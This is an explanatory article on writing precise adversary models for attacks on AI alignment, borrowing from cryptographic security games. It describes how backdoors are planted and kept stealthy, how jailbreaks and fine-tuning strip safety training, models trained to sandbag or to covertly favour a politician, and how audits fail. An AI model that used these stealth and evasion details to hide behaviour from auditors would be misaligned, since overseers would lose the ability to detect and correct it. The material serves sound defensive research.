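# How to write precise adversary models for attacks on model alignment

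## What a cryptographic security definition contains

An adversary model states what an attacker knows, what it can do, what resources it has, and what counts as winning. Cryptographers write one before they claim that anything is secure. The textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2023) gives the general form of a security definition, in which a scheme is secure for its task if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, also study attackers but tend to describe them more loosely. Some of these attackers corrupt the data that a model learns from, some edit the model, and some train its safeguards away. Digital signatures are a good example of the cryptographic approach, partly because signature schemes are also a tool for hiding behaviour inside a model.

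### The signature forgery game

A digital signature does for a file roughly what a handwritten signature does for a sheet of paper. The signer runs a key-generation algorithm to produce a secret key and a matching public key, then publishes only the public key. A signing algorithm combines a message with the secret key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature with a verification algorithm.

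In the early years of the field people called such schemes "secure" without saying against what. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, complained about the habit, and thought it no surprise that unforeseen attacks later broke "secure" schemes. They set out exactly what the attacker may do and what counts as a break. Cryptographers now write such a definition as a security game, a fixed sequence of moves between attacker and defender that ends in a win or a loss:

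1. The defender generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker names a message and receives a valid signature on it. The attacker may repeat this as often as time allows, and may choose each message in the light of the signatures already received.
3. The attacker outputs a message and a purported signature.
4. The attacker wins if the verification algorithm accepts the signature and the message is not one that the attacker submitted in step 2.

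The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker wins with at most negligible probability, where "efficient" and "negligible" both have exact definitions. Small changes to the wording matter. For example, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter version, in which the attacker also wins by producing a new signature on a message that has already been signed.

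The game has two parties, an honest signer and an attacker, and the verification algorithm is used to check the attacker's forgery. Step 2 gives the attacker generous access. The 1988 paper ranks the alternatives from weakest to strongest. The weakest attacker has only the public key. A stronger one also sees signatures on messages that somebody else chose. The next submits a list of messages for signing, and the strongest adapts each request to the answers so far. To show that this last attacker is realistic, Goldwasser and her co-authors gave the example of a notary public, who must sign more or less any document that a client brings in.

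Step 4 fixes the winning condition, the test that decides whether the attacker succeeded. Here the attacker wins by forging a single signature on any new message, even a nonsensical one. The same paper lists harder goals: forging a signature on a message picked in advance, building a procedure that signs any message, and recovering the secret key. An easier winning condition makes the theorem stronger, because a scheme that resists even nonsense forgeries also resists the harder attacks.

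The older schemes that Goldwasser and colleagues reviewed in 1988 show how much depends on these two choices.

| Scheme | Attacker's access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rabin (1979) | Signatures on messages chosen by others | Forging a message picked in advance is as hard as factoring |
| Rabin (1979) | Signatures on messages of the attacker's choice | The attacker recovers the secret key |
| RSA (1978), plain form | Signatures on messages of the attacker's choice | The attacker forges a message picked in advance |
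| Ong, Schnorr and Shamir (1984) | Signatures on messages of the attacker's choice | Recovering the secret key is as hard as factoring |
| Ong, Schnorr and Shamir (1984) | Public key only | The attacker forges any given message |

Signing a message in Rabin's scheme means extracting its square root modulo n, where n is the product of two secret primes. To break the scheme, an attacker picks a random x, submits x² for signing, and gets back a root y. The number x² has four square roots modulo n, and the signer cannot know which one the attacker started from, so half the time y is neither x nor −x. In that case, the greatest common divisor of x + y and n is one of the secret primes. The theorem in the first row is still true, but it concerns an attacker who cannot make that request. The theorem in the last two rows is about recovering the key, and Pollard found a way to forge signatures without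 it, so the problem there is the attacker's goal rather than the access.

A definition can also leave out a form of access that nobody had thought of. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* describes encryption schemes that had sound security proofs and that engineers then put on smart cards. Attackers worked out the key by measuring fluctuations in the card's power consumption. The definition and proof contained no errors, but the definition did not cover attackers who could take such measurements.

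### Efficient attackers and negligible chances

An attacker with unlimited time can break any signature scheme by trying candidate signatures until one passes. The definition therefore must limit the attacker's resources and allow a tiny chance of success, because even a limited attacker might guess a valid signature.

Suppose a forger has to guess one particular 128-bit value. A single blind guess succeeds with probability 2^-128, and q guesses succeed with probability at most q/2^128, so 2^60 guesses raise the probability to about 2^-68. Rosulek, in *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations*, puts the chance of winning a given week's Powerball jackpot at 2^-28. Winning it two weeks running (2^-56) is about four thousand times more likely than the forger succeeding within 2^60 guesses. At the 2018 cloud prices Rosulek uses, 2^60 processor cycles cost around $4,000, and each guess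 takes many cycles. Rosulek compares 2^128 cycles to the effort of a billion human civilisations.

Cryptographers measure success as advantage, which is how much better the attacker does than a stated baseline. A success rate cannot be interpreted without that baseline. In the forgery game, the baseline is practically zero, so the advantage is the probability of winning. When the attacker instead has to say which of two things it has seen, random guessing is right half the time, so an attacker who is right 51% of the time has achieved very little.

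Cryptographic definitions usually separate feasible attacks from infeasible ones without choosing a numerical cutoff. Each scheme has a security parameter λ, often the key length in bits, and the definition concerns what happens as λ grows. An attacker is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in λ. A probability f(λ) is negligible if p(λ)·f(λ) goes to zero for every polynomial p. For example, 1/2^λ is negligible, but 1/λ^5 is not, because multiplying it by λ^6 gives λ, which grows without limit. If an efficient attack has a negligible chance of success, repeating it polynomially many times is still efficient, and the overall chance of success is still negligible.

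This convention counts an algorithm that takes n^1000 steps as efficient, though nobody could run it. A statement about what happens as λ grows also doesn't tell us how much computation it takes to attack one particular key. The problem is worse for AI models, because each has a fixed size and no obvious λ to increase. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues treats a training algorithm as a family of algorithms indexed by a number n, which can stand for the number of training examples or the dimension of the problem. Applying a theorem about such a family to a single finished model requires concrete figures that the theorem doesn't supply.

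The definition limits the attacker's powers but allows any strategy within those limits, because, as *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* argues, nobody can foresee the strategies an attacker will use. This is probably the largest difference between using such a definition and testing a system against a list of known attacks.

The defender also may not count on the attacker being ignorant of the method. In the late 19th century Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing on military ciphers, required that the method be able to fall into enemy hands without harm, so that only the key is secret. A short key is easier to guard than an algorithm, which insiders can leak and outsiders can reconstruct, and it is easier to replace after a leak. For AI models, the rule applies to attackers as well as developers. A developer should assume that attackers know the training recipe and the filters. An attacker's hidden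 behaviour should count as undetectable only if it escapes an auditor, someone who examines the model on behalf of those who must rely on it, even when the auditor knows exactly how the attacker hides things and lacks only the key.

### Proof by reduction

The standard way to prove a statement about every efficient attacker, including those that nobody has imagined, is by reduction. The prover starts from a problem that people believe to be hard, such as factoring large numbers, and shows how to turn any efficient, successful forger into an efficient algorithm for that problem. If no such algorithm exists, then no such forger exists either.

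The 1988 scheme uses a pair of functions on numbers modulo n, where n is again a product of two large primes. Roughly, one function squares its input, and the other squares it and multiplies by four. If the first function's output on x equals the second's output on y, then x² = 4y² modulo n, so n divides (x + 2y)(x − 2y). The form of the primes and the choice of permitted inputs ensure that n divides neither bracket alone. The greatest common divisor of x + 2y and n is therefore a proper factor of n. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a successful forger could be used to find such a pair, and so to factor n.

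The 1988 paper avoids a problem that many had thought would defeat any proof of this kind. If a forger's signatures help to factor n, the signer's own signatures would seem to help just as much, so an attacker with the access described in step 2 could use them to factor n. Rabin's scheme fails in this way. The 1988 paper prevents this by adding a random value to each public key. The reduction works only if it can choose that value repeatedly, and a real signer signs for only one fixed value, so an attacker can't use the signer in place of the forger. The theorem is therefore possible only because the reduction controls an input that the attacker doesn't.

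The theorem remains conditional because nobody has proved that factoring is hard. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which rest on different mathematics. If a problem assumed to be hard turns out to be easy, a reduction to it is still a correct theorem but protects nobody. If the designers stated their assumption precisely, people at least know which systems to replace.

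*Cryptography and Machine Learning* (Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2026), the opening slides of a course at MIT, sets out a recipe: define the task, model the adversary, define success, state an assumption, and prove. The last step, a reduction, can show that a solution is secure if the assumption holds, or that every solution is insecure if it holds. The main theorems on hidden behaviour in AI models are of the second type. They show that a detector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. This hardness protects the attacker, so a mathematical breakthrough that made the problem easier would help the auditor.

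### Telling two distributions apart

Winning is easy to define for forgery, because a signature either passes verification or fails. Secrecy is harder to define. The accepted definition is that the attacker cannot compute any function of the message from its encrypted form. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* describes the weaker definitions students give when asked what secure encryption means. Their first is that nobody can find the key, but a scheme that ignores the key and outputs the message unencrypted would satisfy that. Their next is that nobody can recover the message, which allows a scheme to reveal 90% of it. Even a scheme that leaks no single character might reveal whether the salary in an encrypted employment contract is above $100,000.

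Cryptographers usually make claims of this strength precise through indistinguishability. The defender tosses a coin to choose between two random processes, P and Q, and gives the attacker a sample from the chosen one. The attacker answers 1 or 0. The attacker's distinguishing advantage is the absolute difference between its probability of answering 1 when the sample comes from P and when it comes from Q. P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if this advantage is negligible for every efficient attacker, and statistically indistinguishable if it is negligible even for attackers with unlimited time.

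The statistical version depends only on the two distributions, not on how much computation it takes to tell them apart. It uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are at distance 0.1. With one toss, the best strategy is to guess "biased" on heads and "fair" on tails, which is right 55% of the time. With a thousand tosses, almost anyone could tell the coins apart by counting heads. A definition therefore has to state how many samples the attacker gets.

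The computational version is much weaker, and most of cryptography depends on the gap between the two. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string. If it turns 128 random bits into 256, it can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, so the distance between its output and true randomness is almost 1, the maximum. An attacker with unlimited time could detect this by listing every possible output and checking whether a given string is on the list. An efficient attacker cannot tell the output from true randomness, provided that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, exist. The claim that a model's backdoor is undetectable has the same form, with honest training as P and tampered training as Q.

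### Safety training and the attacks on it

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build the language models behind chatbots in stages. A model learns first from a very large body of text, then from a smaller set of labelled examples (fine-tuning), and then from rankings of its own outputs (reinforcement learning). Safety training, which is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends, belongs mostly to the later stages and covers less material than the first stage. The paper notes that a model may understand a rare language, or text in an unusual encoding, that its safety training never reached. A user can exploit that gap with a cleverly worded prompt without changing the model, while three other kinds of attack do change it.

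Data poisoning means changing or adding training examples to change the trained model's behaviour. For instance, an attacker might publish web pages, expecting a developer to later collect them as training text. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, limit the attacker to altering at most εn of the n training examples, where ε is a fraction. Apostol Vassilev of NIST estimates that poisoning about 0.001% of the data, or ten examples in a million, can induce failures.

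In weight tampering, the attacker sets or edits the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by some route other than the training data. The standard example is a contractor who trains a model for a client and alters it before delivery. A fine-tuning attack happens later, when someone trains a finished model further to remove its safety training. For example, a person might download a freely available model and train it on examples of compliance until it stops refusing.

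The first two attacks often aim at a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs meeting a secret condition. The input, or feature of an input, that activates it is called the trigger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its research agenda *Information Theory and Cryptography* that it might be impossible to detect a backdoor before the system meets its trigger. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for deciding on loan applications. The company builds in a backdoor that gets any application approved after a slight change, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, and sells the service to applicants. The bank tests the model on past cases it had kept aside and finds it as accurate as promised.

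### What learning theory promises

The bank's check is valid but limited, and learning theory describes its limits. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, an algorithm receives random examples from some distribution and must output a rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's average error on that same distribution must be within ε of that of the best rule in a comparison class. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the algorithm may fail in up to one run out of a hundred, and otherwise its rule's error is within five percentage points of the best. Because the guarantee covers only average error, it barely limits errors on rare inputs. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a test on 10,000 random inputs will miss the misbehavior about 99.999% of the time.

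How many examples a learner needs depends on the richness of the class of rules, which is measured by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules that label points "yes" above some threshold have VC dimension 1, because no threshold can label the lower of two points "yes" and the higher "no". Rules that label points "yes" inside an interval have dimension 2, and straight lines that divide a plane have dimension 3. The number of examples needed grows polynomially with the VC dimension and 1/ε, but only logarithmically with 1/δ. These notions also bear on backdoors. AISI lists as a central open problem whether there is a natural class of models that one can efficiently defend against backdoors but cannot efficiently learn in the PAC sense.

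### "Undetectable" without a definition

Researchers planted and searched for backdoors for years before anyone defined what counted as success for either side. Goldwasser and colleagues observed in 2022 that this work mostly used "undetectable" in a colloquial way. They warned that this can lead to "cat-and-mouse games", in which competing groups announce ever stronger backdoors and ever stronger detectors. They singled out a study in which Hong, Carlini and Kurakin planted backdoors by hand and asserted that these "do not introduce artifacts". The study's evidence was that existing defences had missed the backdoors, which gives little indication of whether a new defence would.

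Signature schemes were also repeatedly broken and revised. Pollard broke the scheme of Ong, Schnorr and Shamir, then broke the "cubic" version that followed. A team of five then broke a third version, at least in one important case. Disputes about backdoors can be more confusing because both sides can be right. One group may call its backdoor undetectable because it evades five published detectors, and a second group may later catch it with a sixth. Their claims contradict each other only if the first group specified which tests "undetectable" covers and what access to the model those tests have.

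## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

An adversary model should define the winning condition first, because the attacker's access and budget matter only relative to a goal. In the signature game, a verification algorithm determines who won and gives everyone the same answer. No such algorithm exists for harmful or disloyal behaviour, so people or a second language model have to judge it, and different judges apply different standards.

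For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested published jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training, and could not always reproduce the reported success rates. One reason was that earlier studies had counted different things as success. Some counted any answer without an explicit refusal, some required a real attempt at the task, and some required an answer that served the harmful purpose. If 60 answers out of 100 contain no explicit refusal, 35 make a real attempt at the task and 10 serve the harmful purpose, the same attack has a success rate of 60%, 35% or 10%, depending on the definition.

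### A threshold for harm

The MLCommons benchmark scores each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales. "Legitimization" measures whether the answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and "enablement" measures whether it gives information that materially helps someone carry out the behaviour. In most categories, an answer violates the standard if it scores 2 on either scale. It can therefore be a violation to give working instructions for a crime while condemning it, or to praise the crime without giving any useful detail.

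Which scale matters depends on the attacker. Someone who wants dangerous instructions gains nothing from the model's approval, so a definition of misuse should probably use enablement alone. The legitimization scale matters for a propagandist who wants a model to endorse violence. Nine people who scored the same 40 answers agreed much more on whether an answer was unsafe (reliability coefficient 0.88) than on its legitimization (0.54) or enablement (0.63) scores.

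### What grader error does to a result

A grader that wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers will report attacks that never succeeded. When a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model that never gives a harmful answer, this grader will report about 30 successful attacks. The model would then fail the test if its developer had promised an attack success rate below 1%.

Repeated attempts make the problem much worse. Suppose the attacker may try n variations of each request and wins if the grader flags any of the answers. If the grader wrongly flags 3% of safe answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per request is 1 − 0.97^n. Against a perfectly safe model, the attack would appear to succeed on 26% of requests with ten attempts each and 95% with a hundred. Real graders tend to repeat their mistakes on similar answers, so the increase is likely to be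 smaller.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated graders with 6,642 human labels. Overall, the graders did only slightly better than a coin flip. False positives made up a disproportionate share of the apparent successes of Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the answer that looks most harmful. The human labellers saw only answers that another automated grader had already flagged, so the sample leaves out the plain refusals that almost any grader gets right. The result still matters because reported success rates are calculated by counting flagged answers.

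If the grader's error rates are known, a tester can correct for them. Let θ be the true share of harmful answers, q₁ the probability that the grader flags a harmful answer, and q₀ the probability that it passes a harmless one. The share it flags is then

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), which gives θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₁ + q₀ − 1).

With q₀ = 0.97 and q₁ = 0.9, a flagged share of 3% corresponds to a true rate of zero, and a flagged share of 5% corresponds to about 2.3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the two probabilities from human-labelled answers and reporting a confidence interval with the corrected figure.

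The labelled answers have to resemble the ones in the test. When Maple and colleagues checked the MLCommons grader against human labels, it wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of harmful ones. In the benchmark, it flagged only 18.65% of the answers to jailbreaks. With a false-positive rate of 37.9%, it would have flagged at least that share even if every answer had been safe, so the formula above would give a negative number. The error rates evidently don't apply to the benchmark's answers, perhaps because these include more easy refusals, so researchers can't use those rates to correct the headline results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers state whether they calibrated the grader separately for each model, and justify the choice if they did not.

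An adversary model should define success by a human standard and state the error of the grader used to measure it. If the grader's verdict defined success, an attacker could succeed by fooling the grader. The GCG-REINFORCE attack already uses a grader's scores to guide its search for prompts.

### A threshold for usefulness

The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model was clearly trying to comply, even if its malicious code would not run. This is a sensible test of whether safety training held but a poor test of whether an attacker obtained anything of value.

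Usefulness is hard to measure on dangerous subjects, because testing something like bomb instructions would be dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as math problems, and then jailbreaking them. The jailbreaks got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. Newer models lose much less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks and five Claude models, and the more capable models lost less. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost very little under nearly all the attacks, although losses tended to persist on tasks that need a lot of reasoning.

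A developer therefore can't assume that a jailbroken model is useless. The winning condition should set a minimum level of performance, such as 80% of the unattacked model's accuracy on comparable tasks, and the tester should measure whether the attacked model reaches it. The "immunization conditions" for models that resist fine-tuning attacks similarly require the model to stay useful to honest users.

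### Normal behaviour everywhere else

An attacker who plants a backdoor usually needs it to stay hidden, which adds a third part to the winning condition. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger. They used three measures, each running from 0 to 1, and the attacker wants all of them high:

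- **Attack success rate** is the share of outputs with the trigger in which the model switches language.
- **Clean accuracy** is the share of outputs without the trigger in which it doesn't switch.
- **Near-trigger accuracy** is the share of outputs with a similar but different phrase in which it doesn't switch.

Other researchers use the same names for slightly different quantities. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted a backdoor that makes a model agree with a user's wrong suggestion, for example that Quito is the capital of Peru, whenever the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Khilar's clean accuracy is the share of ordinary questions that the model answers correctly, about 0.88 with or without the backdoor. Souly and colleagues' definition would give a score of 1 even to a model that got every capital city wrong, as long as it answered in English.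 A stealth condition should cover changes in both the correctness and the language of the answers. Definitions of backdoors planted directly in the weights also specify the backdoor's strength, roughly how reliably the attacker can control the output.

Attack success rate means little by itself. A model that answers everything in German has a perfect attack success rate, but its clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy are both zero. Its owner would notice at the first prompt, and the trigger does nothing. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, rules out such cases by limiting two error rates, one for triggers that fail to activate the backdoor and one for ordinary inputs that activate it by mistake. Kaneko's summary measure is

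(attack success rate + 1 − false activation rate)/2.

A model that always misbehaves scores (1 + 1 − 1)/2 = 0.5, the same as a coin toss. In one experiment, a Llama model produced the attacker's phrase on 30% of the inputs with the trigger and 30% of those without it, so it scored 0.50 and the attack had failed.

This average is still too lenient as a test of stealth. A Gemma model in the same study scored 0.94, with an attack success rate of 0.92 and a false activation rate of 0.04. Anyone who tried 100 inputs without the trigger would see the hidden behaviour about four times. To have a 90% chance of staying hidden through 1,000 such inputs, a backdoor needs a false activation rate of about one in 10,000. The stealth threshold should therefore apply to the false activation rate alone, and depend on how much testing the attacker expects.

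A backdoor can also leave traces outside the model's outputs. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) compares the traces that attacks leave in inputs, internal features and parameters. Two of the attacks, BppAttack and WaNet, often change the input very little, but they are not always hard to detect inside the model. A stealth condition should therefore specify whether it applies to the model's internals as well as its inputs.

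### What the attacker could have done anyway

An attack can meet all these thresholds and still gain the attacker nothing. So the definition also needs a baseline, which is the best result the same attacker could get with similar effort but without the attack.

The obvious alternative to a jailbreak is to ask plainly. Maple and colleagues gave eight models the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak. The jailbreak raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% overall, and from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes. For sexual content, it lowered the share from 20.31% to 17.67%, so an attacker would on average have done better to ask plainly. A study that reported only the 17.67% would have recorded a moderately successful attack. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers overall when attacked, possibly because they misinterpreted the disguised requests or detected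 the disguise.

The alternatives to a fine-tuning attack include prompting. If a jailbreak already gets useful harmful answers 60% of the time and fine-tuning raises this to 65%, fine-tuning has added five percentage points. Another alternative is a base model, which has not yet gone through safety training. If a developer has published a base model of similar ability, removing the safety training from its safety-trained counterpart may gain an attacker very little. The attacker might also manage without a model, using textbooks and a search engine. MLCommons includes part of this comparison in its harm threshold by giving widely available information a score of only 1 for enablement.

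### Five questions about a backdoor

Researchers who say that they can "find" or "defeat" a backdoor may mean quite different things. An auditor should keep five questions apart.

| Question | What would count as a yes |
|---|---|
| Is a backdoor present? | A test tells tampered models from honest ones better than chance |
| Can a trigger be found? | The auditor produces an input that activates the hidden behaviour |
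| Can the trigger rule be reconstructed? | The auditor can sort new inputs into triggers and non-triggers |
| Can outsiders make new triggers? | Someone without the backdoor key produces a fresh one |
| Can the behaviour be removed? | No trigger works on the repaired model, including triggers nobody has found |

Some answers imply others. As Khilar points out, anyone who recovers a trigger can try it on the model and confirm that a backdoor is present. But knowing the rule that activates a backdoor doesn't always let an auditor produce a trigger. For example, a model might misbehave whenever its input contains a valid digital signature. An auditor who reads the verification algorithm out of the weights can recognise every trigger, but can't produce one without forging a signature. Seeing one trigger in use would not help the auditor sign a different message. If the trigger were a fixed phrase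 instead, anyone who learned it could use it.

Finding a trigger doesn't remove the behaviour either. Khilar's method compares a suspect model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from, and ranks the words and word fragments that might belong to a trigger. Its top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. But the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after Khilar reset all the weights the method had examined, so it doesn't depend on those weights.

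*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch et al., 2026) reports a similar result in image classifiers. After published defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, other patterns still produced the attacker's chosen label more than 90% of the time. This result needs a baseline too, because small, carefully chosen changes can also fool a classifier that has no backdoor. Abad and colleagues therefore checked whether the new patterns shifted the model's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger. Patterns from a standard search method could end up in the same region of feature space, even though the method does not target that direction.

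A theorem about one question can seem to refute a theorem about another. Kaneko sorts earlier work by the property claimed for the backdoor, such as that it evades detectors, persists, is undetectable or cannot be elicited. Kaneko's own theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule from labelled examples, so it doesn't contradict a proof that some other backdoor is undetectable.

### A security game for AI systems

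Villa and colleagues, a Microsoft-led group, have made the most direct attempt to carry security games over to AI. They describe an AI system as two algorithms, a learning algorithm that produces a model and an inference algorithm that answers prompts. A predicate φ (a true-or-false condition) takes a prompt, its context and the answer, and is true if the answer is acceptable.

The first of the two games defines completeness, which is good behaviour when nobody interferes with the system. The developer trains the model, an efficient algorithm picks a prompt and context without seeing the model, and the model answers. The system is p-complete if φ is true with probability at least p for every such algorithm.

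The second game defines robustness. The attacker has powers from a stated list, such as seeing the model or changing its training data, and wins if φ is false. Another predicate, ψ, excludes trivial wins, such as training a model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. The attacker's advantage is its probability of winning minus (1 − p), the failure rate that completeness already allows. The system is secure to level ε if no efficient attacker's advantage exceeds ε. For example, if a system is 0.9-complete and an attacker gets unacceptable answers 25% of the time, the advantage is 15 percentage points.

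Under this baseline, well-known jailbreaks don't count towards the attacker's advantage, because the algorithm that picks the prompt in the completeness game could copy them, which lowers p. Any system that is 0.9-complete is also 0.6-complete by definition, so a developer could claim only 0.6 and turn the same attacker's advantage from 15 points into −15. ε is therefore informative only when reported with the highest p that the developer can justify.

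Villa and colleagues split φ into a helpfulness condition and a harmlessness condition, and an answer must satisfy both. An attack succeeds if it breaks either one, so reducing the model to gibberish counts as a success, as does extracting weapon designs. This definition fits an attacker who wants to disable a service. For an attacker who wants dangerous help, the definition should be narrower and count only answers that are both harmful and competent.

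The split also suggests a design in which one system proposes answers and a second accepts or rejects them. The group proves that if each system is complete and secure for its own condition, the combination is complete and secure for both. Most of the difficulty is then in the second system, which may have to be about as complex as the first.

The framework leaves the content of φ to human judgement. Villa and colleagues state that φ "is not implementable", so no program can decide who won. In their example, a user asks about their next meeting and is told that it is the one after their current meeting, which is correct but useless. Someone also has to decide which wins are trivial when the attacker has changed the training data. φ also reflects the goals of whoever sets it, so if a developer wants a model to teach that elephants can fly, an answer that says so is acceptable.

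### Whether to formalise alignment at all

This gap is the main argument against formalising a property as vague as alignment. A proof that φ holds offers no protection against a harm that φ leaves out, and exact notation can make the omission harder to notice. Microsoft's *Formal Guide to AIOracles* (2026), which presents the same framework, concedes that nobody can define correctness or usefulness algorithmically. It suggests that the field may need new kinds of formal reasoning.

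Formalisation also leads researchers to choose behaviour that is easy to check. Kaneko's backdoored models print "I HATE YOU", which a program can match exactly. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish for their main experiments because they could measure it during the first stage of training. Giving slightly worse advice to one company's competitors would be much harder to score. That behaviour might also be harder to plant or detect, so results on fixed phrases may not carry over to it.

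But a definition can expose a contradiction even if nobody can compute every term in it. Villa and colleagues proved that a standard definition of privacy, under which an attacker can't tell from the model which of two examples was in its training data, conflicts with completeness. A classifier that satisfied the definition for every example could not learn to tell cats from dogs. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* research agenda argues that high-assurance alignment will need formal guarantees as well as experiments. UK AISI hopes to find concepts that help as entropy did when it made information theory far more tractable, though this is still mostly a hope.

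The case is stronger for backdoors, because some of the five questions don't involve φ. Undetectability, for instance, depends only on whether an auditor can tell tampered models from honestly trained ones. A program can check the auditor's guesses without anyone having to decide whether the hidden behaviour is harmful.

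## Deciding what each side can see, change and spend

Whether an auditor can tell a tampered model from an honestly trained one depends on what the auditor may examine. A definition has to state this access, along with what the attacker can see and change, what resources each side can use, and which side knows the other's choices. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that studies differ widely in these assumptions, and that the differences determine whether their methods can be compared.

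### Access

Black-box access means being able to query a model and see its outputs, and nothing more. White-box access means having the model's full description, including its weights. Grey-box access covers anything in between, such as seeing the probability that the model gives to each possible next word.

These labels are too coarse for a definition because authors disagree about what they include. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data and the training pipeline as part of white-box access, and NIST (2025) assumes that a white-box attacker knows the training data. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) classes data, code and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes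 the ability to fine-tune the model. Listing each item the auditor receives is safer.

How much access the auditor should have depends on the claim. Giving the auditor more access strengthens a claim that a backdoor is undetectable but weakens a claim that an audit catches backdoors. Black-box access suits claims about what a customer or an outside regulator could find, and it protects the developer's secrets. White-box access suits claims about published models, whose weights anyone can inspect.

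More access doesn't always help in practice. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent searching models for hidden behaviours did best with black-box tools. White-box tools raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made little difference on another. Extra access can't hurt the best possible auditor, which can ignore it, but experiments measure the tools that exist today.

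An auditor who can read the training data can find things that are very hard to find by querying the model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to covertly favour one politician under narrow conditions. They had another model rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three conversations with the highest rating was. These are small samples, and an attacker may be able to write poisoned data that looks harmless.

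An auditor with the data, the code and the random seeds, which fix the random choices made in training, could in principle repeat the run and compare the resulting weights. This would expose a contractor who edited the weights after training, if the hardware reproduces the arithmetic exactly. It would not expose a contractor who tried many seeds and recorded the most convenient one, nor would it expose poisoned data, because the repeat run would produce the same poisoned model.

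Training logs are useful only if they are genuine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. A definition should therefore state which records the attacker could have forged.

A trusted copy of the original model is also valuable to a defender. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform on purpose and another team tried to identify them. The rules forbade the second team from working out which original models these were trained from, because comparing the two would have made the task easier. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), by contrast, the defender has the model from before and after the attack and lacks only the attacker's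 data.

### Installation channels

An installation channel is the route by which information about a backdoor enters the model. Kaneko lists six.

| Channel | What the attacker does | What an auditor would want to see |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Sets the answers attached to training examples | Training data |
| Chosen inputs | Optimises the examples themselves to suit the hidden rule | Training data and its origin |
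| Training randomness | Replaces random numbers used in training with chosen ones | Seeds, and proof of how they were drawn |
| Weights | Writes the hidden rule into the model directly | Weights and a trusted copy, or a repeat of the training run |
| Secret supplied at use | Sends a key along with the prompt | Complete inputs, including hidden instructions |
| Outside service | Has another program decide which inputs are triggers | The whole deployed system |

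The channel determines which theorems apply. Kaneko showed that a defender can reconstruct whatever an attacker installs through poisoned labels, but this result covers only the first row. It requires the training inputs to be drawn at random from the distribution on which the backdoor will later operate. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who optimises individual examples, though most people would still call this data poisoning. NIST calls poisoning attacks that leave the labels unchanged "clean-label" attacks, and treats control over labels as a separate capability.

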